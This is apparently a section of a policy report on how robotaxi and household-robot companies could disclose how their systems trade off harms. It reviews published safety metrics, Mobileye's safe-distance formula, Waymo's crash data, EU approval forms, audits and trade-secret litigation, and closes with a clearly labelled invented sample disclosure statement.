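Passing distances are especially hard to hide. A cycling group with a camera above a busy street could measure a few thousand overtakes and announce that one company's cars leave cyclists 30 centimetres less room than its rival's. The company would then have to explain its rule to people who first heard about it from critics.

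## Partial disclosure: current practice and options

Robotaxi companies already publish a lot about safety, mostly about how often their cars crash or how the companies decide new software is ready for the road. Very little of it would help a cyclist predict how much room a car will leave.

### What companies say about ranking harms

In *Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry*, Martinho, Herber and colleagues (2021) searched 86 reports from 29 companies with permits to test self-driving cars in California. More companies wrote about safety and cybersecurity than about any other ethical issue, and none wrote about fairness or non-discrimination. Companies accepted that crashes would still happen, but none discussed a choice between victims.

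Nuro, which makes delivery vehicles that carry no people, came closest to publishing a rule for trading off harms. It wrote in 2018 that in an unavoidable collision, its vehicle could put people and occupied vehicles ahead of its own cargo. This ranking was easy to publish because few people would object to it. The search covered only downloadable PDF reports, so other companies may have said more in blog posts.

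Waymo has since published much more about its procedures. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list twelve criteria that the company uses to decide whether to release new software. Four of them bear directly on harm tradeoffs:

- predicted collisions per million miles, sorted by severity and compared with human drivers
- how well the car avoids collisions that other road users start, with different passing scores for different groups of scenarios
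- how the car behaves close to pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists
- how often the car stops improperly, gets stranded or delays other vehicles

Waymo sets a target for each criterion before a review, but Favarò and colleagues leave the targets out. They think industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure. They also write that no criterion dominates the others and that Waymo doesn't formally rank them. A committee of senior leaders recommends whether to release the software, and a safety board decides. An outsider therefore can't tell whether Waymo would release a version that blocked traffic less often but passed cyclists slightly closer. The criteria also apply only to releasing software, which is a different decision from the one the planner makes when the car is behind a bicycle.

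Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, uses three levels of severity: collision, injury and death. Zoox (2026) predicts how many miles its cars will drive per event at each level, and counts harm to anyone involved, including passengers, pedestrians and cyclists. The total therefore stays the same if the cars injure one more cyclist and one fewer passenger. Zoox doesn't give the figure its fleet currently reaches (The Next Web, 2026). Its cars also have a separate collision checker that can veto the main system's chosen path, so a full account of how they trade off harms would have to cover both.

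Tesla and the Chinese company Baidu have published crash rates too. In late 2025 Tesla reported how far its customers drove between major collisions while supervising its driving software. Those figures depend on the customers' alertness as well as the software. Baidu reported about one airbag deployment for every 10 million kilometres its Apollo Go robotaxis drove, a measure that misses many injuries to cyclists.

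Makers of household robots can avoid some tradeoffs by having the robots refuse certain tasks. In 2025 the humanoid maker 1X said its NEO robot would not handle hot, heavy or sharp objects. A robot that follows this rule never carries a pan of hot oil past a child. But the rule doesn't determine which way the robot should fall if it loses its balance between a toddler and a glass table.

### Mobileye's safe-distance model

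Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, published a safety model in 2017 that is precise enough to calculate with. The model, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, defines a safe distance between vehicles, the proper response when the distance becomes too short, and who is to blame if a crash follows. For one car following another, the minimum safe distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

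Here *v* is the speed of the rear car and *u* the speed of the front car. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond and may accelerate at up to *a* in that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least *b*, while the front car may brake as hard as *B*. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the front car's braking distance.

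Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with a response time of half a second. If *a* is 3, *b* is 4 and *B* is 8 metres per second squared, the safe distance is about 28 metres. If the company assumes that its own car will brake at 6 instead of 4, the distance falls to 16.5 metres. A company could therefore publish the formula without the values it uses, and people would still be unable to calculate the distance.

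If the model's assumptions hold, a car that follows the model never causes a crash. Martinho and colleagues quote a report in which Intel, Mobileye's owner, promised that the car would always brake in time for a pedestrian unless the pedestrian was running "super-humanly fast".

This rule covers safe distance and blame but doesn't rank harms. Suppose the model requires at least 1 metre between the car and a cyclist and at least 0.8 metres between the car and an oncoming lorry, and the road leaves 40 centimetres to spare. By the model's definition, the car is safe whether it gives all 40 centimetres to the cyclist or all of them to the lorry.

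Blame is also a poor guide to how bad a crash is, as nuTonomy's rulebook experiment showed. The model does require a car to avoid a crash that someone else causes, if it can do so without causing another. If every way of avoiding the crash would cause another, the model does not rank the victims.

However, the assumed braking rates do trade safety for time, since a shorter gap between cars lets more of them use the road. The rates are therefore worth publishing along with the formula.

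### What crash statistics leave out

Waymo's crash figures are the most detailed evidence that a robotaxi company has put in front of the public. Waymo compares its crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The table shows crashes in which somebody was injured. (The totals in the last row come from multiplying Waymo's published rates by the distance.)

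| Type of crash | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| All injury crashes | 1,023 | 182 | 82% |

Waymo's nine crashes with cyclists are a small sample, but if the true average for that distance were 17, about a quarter of the human figure, the chance of nine or fewer would be less than 3%. Crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists make up about 20% of the human total and 13% of Waymo's. So there is no sign that Waymo reduced total injuries at the expense of vulnerable road users, which is the main thing a sceptical cyclist would want to rule out.

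The figures still don't show how a car divided the harm within a crash, because Waymo counts each crash once, by the worst injury anyone suffered. If a car swerves away from a cyclist and the crash injures both its passenger and a lorry driver, the total rises by one, whoever was hurt more. Waymo also doesn't say who was at fault, and it doesn't report deaths separately, because its cars haven't driven far enough for a reliable comparison.

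The figures also do not separate software versions, so a recent change in how the cars pass cyclists would hardly show in a total that goes back years. The comparison covers only ordinary city streets, and analysts caution, according to Quartz (2026), that the cars drive only on roads Waymo has mapped in advance.

Waymo (2025) reports that the company narrowed its main page to the more serious outcomes in June 2025, though readers can still download figures for minor crashes. A cyclist could not learn from the page or the downloads how many times a car passed too close without touching anyone.

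Recall reports sometimes reveal a specific decision. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and carried on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) covers Zoox cars that, in rare cases, could start moving without continuing to detect a person lying beside them. Both reports reveal more about the cars' decisions than a crash rate does. But they became public only after the cars were on the road and the companies had found the problems.

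### What regulators and auditors see

Restricted disclosure lets a regulator examine a system earlier. When a company applies for EU type approval, it fills in a form set out in Annex I of the European Commission's 2022 regulation. Under item 17.5, the company provides the system's specifications in normal and emergency operation, its acceptance criteria, and a demonstration that it meets them. Under item 17.6, the company describes the safety concept, including an outline of the software and how the system handles failures.

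The regulation defines emergency operation as a response to events that need prompt action to limit harm to people or damage to property. A harm-tradeoff rule would therefore fit naturally in the emergency specifications, while the usual gap left for a cyclist belongs under normal operation. But the form has no field for how the car ranks harms. A manufacturer could write that its car brakes or steers to minimise risk, and the authority would have to ask how the car compares a cyclist's risk with a passenger's. The acceptance criteria may not help either. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (2025) finds it unclear how the rules deal with anything beyond net accident statistics.

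Companies elsewhere also prefer to show the details only to regulators. When Waymo published its method for building a safety case, a structured argument that its cars are safe enough, a spokesperson told The Verge that the cases themselves typically go to regulators because they often contain sensitive business information. But regulators can make some of their files public. California's Public Utilities Commission, for example, publishes Waymo's January 2026 letter asking it to approve an updated passenger safety plan.

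An independent auditor can read the confidential material and publish a verdict. In 2025 the testing company TÜV SÜD audited how Waymo manages its safety case. According to Waymo (2025), the auditors reviewed policies, interviewed staff and confirmed that the programme met an industry guide and the international standard ISO 15026-2. The audit is useful evidence that Waymo follows a careful process, but Waymo's announcement gives no thresholds, so readers can't tell from it how much risk to a cyclist the process allows.

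Auditing a harm-tradeoff rule requires deciding what counts as passing. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, found that practitioners struggled to define "safe enough" and had no generally effective solution. An auditor could still check narrower claims, for example that the planner never gives a passenger's injury more weight than a cyclist's.

IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5, with separate requirements for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and expert advisers in legal disputes. A developer might therefore promise investigators a detailed record and users a simple explanation of what the machine just did. The standard does not rank harms, but a regulator could use its levels to specify what each group should see.

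### The trade-secret argument

Companies often justify restricting disclosure by saying their rules are trade secrets. Waymo tested this argument in California in 2022, after someone asked the Department of Motor Vehicles for the company's application to deploy driverless cars. The department let Waymo black out what it considered secret, and the requester challenged the redactions. The department then told Waymo it would release everything unless a court stopped it, so Waymo sued.

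GovTech's *Waymo Sues DMV to Keep Robotaxi Safety Data Secret* lists what the company wanted to hide, including how it would handle emergencies, what limits its cars had in tunnels and on steep hills, and descriptions of crashes. Some of the DMV's questions were also blacked out. Waymo argued that releasing such information would discourage companies from investing in California.

In *Waymo LLC v. California Department of Motor Vehicles* (2022), the Superior Court of California issued a tentative ruling for Waymo and granted a preliminary injunction. It thought that Waymo was very likely to win and that letting competitors read the material could do great harm. But the department didn't oppose the injunction, and the requester never appeared. California law doesn't protect a trade secret if keeping it would conceal fraud or "otherwise work injustice". The court had no evidence of either,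 so it didn't have to decide whether hiding a risk from the people who bear it could be an injustice.

The trade-secret argument is strong for trained networks and libraries of test scenarios. A rival that obtained Waymo's would save years of work, and companies would invest less if competitors could copy them freely. The argument is much weaker for the ranking of harms. Knowing that a car gives passengers and cyclists equal weight doesn't help a rival build a car that can recognise a cyclist in the rain. Information also has to be secret to be a trade secret, and a rival can measure passing distances on a public street.

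Companies disagree about what has to stay secret. In 2025 Tesla had the descriptions of its robotaxi crashes redacted from federal data as confidential business information, while Waymo's descriptions were readable.

A legislature that wants publication should say so before companies hand over their files. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court treated a pesticide maker's safety data as property but held that the company had no claim to compensation for data it submitted after Congress made clear that the government might disclose it. A state could similarly make publication a condition of new permits, but it would have more trouble publishing files it had promised to keep confidential.

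### Five options compared

The table compares five ways to disclose a harm-tradeoff rule. A company could combine several of them.

| Option | Can outsiders contest it? | Can anyone check it? | Does it work for learned systems? | Gaming | Liability | Backlash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public principles | Barely, because they are so vague | Hardly | Yes, but readers learn little | Almost no risk | Low | Low |
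| Public ordering | Yes, though not the exact tradeoffs | Partly, through tests | Only if tests confirm that the car follows it | Low | Moderate, higher if it puts delay above safety | Depends on the ranking; equal weight probably offends least |
| Public numbers | Yes, in detail | Only with the car's risk estimates as well | Poorly, since the numbers may not exist | Some for braking gaps, little for passing distances | High, since lawyers can quote the price of an injury | High |
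| Confidential numbers, public audit verdict | Only the verdict and the auditor's criteria | By the auditor | Only if the auditor tests behaviour | Very low | Low at first, but a court can order disclosure | Low unless the numbers leak |
| Public behavioural test results | Yes, and without technical knowledge | Yes, if others can repeat the tests | Yes | Low, if companies delay results that reveal unfixed weaknesses | Moderate, since poor results are evidence too | Moderate if a rival does better |

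Companies already have much of what they need to produce behavioural test results. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo runs each candidate version through simulated conflicts and scores it on collisions and serious injuries.

Companies that publish test results should include how the car avoided each crash, because a collision rate alone doesn't show whether the car gave way or got past before the person arrived. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in scenarios where a person crosses the road away from a crosswalk. The car hit the person in 78 of 99 runs, usually because it braked too late and too gently. It did slightly better in the high-risk runs, with 33 collisions in 45, than in the low-risk ones, with 21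 in 27. But in all 12 high-risk runs without a collision, the car had got past before the person arrived. It gave way in only six of the 99 runs.

An audit verdict is most useful when the public can read the question the auditor answered. The company could also publish a digital fingerprint of the confidential file, a short code that changes if anybody edits the numbers. Years later, a court could then check that the file the company handed over was the same one the auditor saw.

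### A sample statement

A robotaxi company's statement might look like this. All the details are invented.

> **How our cars trade off risks.** *Software version:* 8.3. *Last change:* 14 October 2026. The car now waits behind a cyclist if an oncoming lorry is less than 120 metres away, down from 130 metres. *Ordering:* The same injury counts equally whether the person is in our car, in another vehicle, on a bicycle or on foot. We do not use age, sex or other personal characteristics to decide whose injury matters more. If every path exceeds our risk limit, the car takes the one with the lowest expected injury, whatever the damage to property. If several paths are within the limit, it weighs injury, damage and delay, and counts a serious injury as 2 million euros. *Thresholds:* The risk limit is a 1 in 100,000 chance of seriously injuring anyone. For overtaking, it is 1 in 10 million. *Exceptions:*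 The car may cross a solid line to give a cyclist room if the other lane is clear. It brakes for animals unless braking would exceed the risk limit. After a collision, it stays still until we have confirmed that nobody is underneath or beside it. *Test evidence:* A trained network chooses the passing distance, so we can report measured distances but cannot guarantee them. In 10,000 simulated overtakes in early October, the car left cyclists at least 1.5 metres in 9,940 and at least 1.2 metres in all. Our data file gives separate results for each group of road users.

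A cycling group could use this to ask why the waiting distance fell, or what happened in the 60 closer passes. It could also work out that a fleet making 100 million overtakes a year, all at the risk limit, would cause about ten serious injuries a year. The price of 2 million euros would probably attract the most hostile headlines, and the company could show that line to an auditor instead of the public. In the EU, the version number would also help after a crash, because the car must record which software it was running.

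For a household robot, the lines on version, last change and equal weight could stay much the same. The thresholds would limit how fast the robot moves near people and how hard it may press against them. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for industrial robots, already gives contact limits for different parts of the body, but they are for adult workers. A home robot would need lower limits for children because the same push does a child more harm, not because a child's injury matters more.

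The exceptions would change most. They would list the tasks the robot refuses and what it does if someone walks in halfway through a task it has accepted, instead of covering solid lines and animals on the road. For a robot that is allowed to cook, the statement might include a rule that the robot puts a hot pan down on the nearest clear surface out of a child's reach, even if that scorches the worktop. The test evidence would then have to include tests with a child-sized dummy, a crowded kitchen and a worktop with no clear space.
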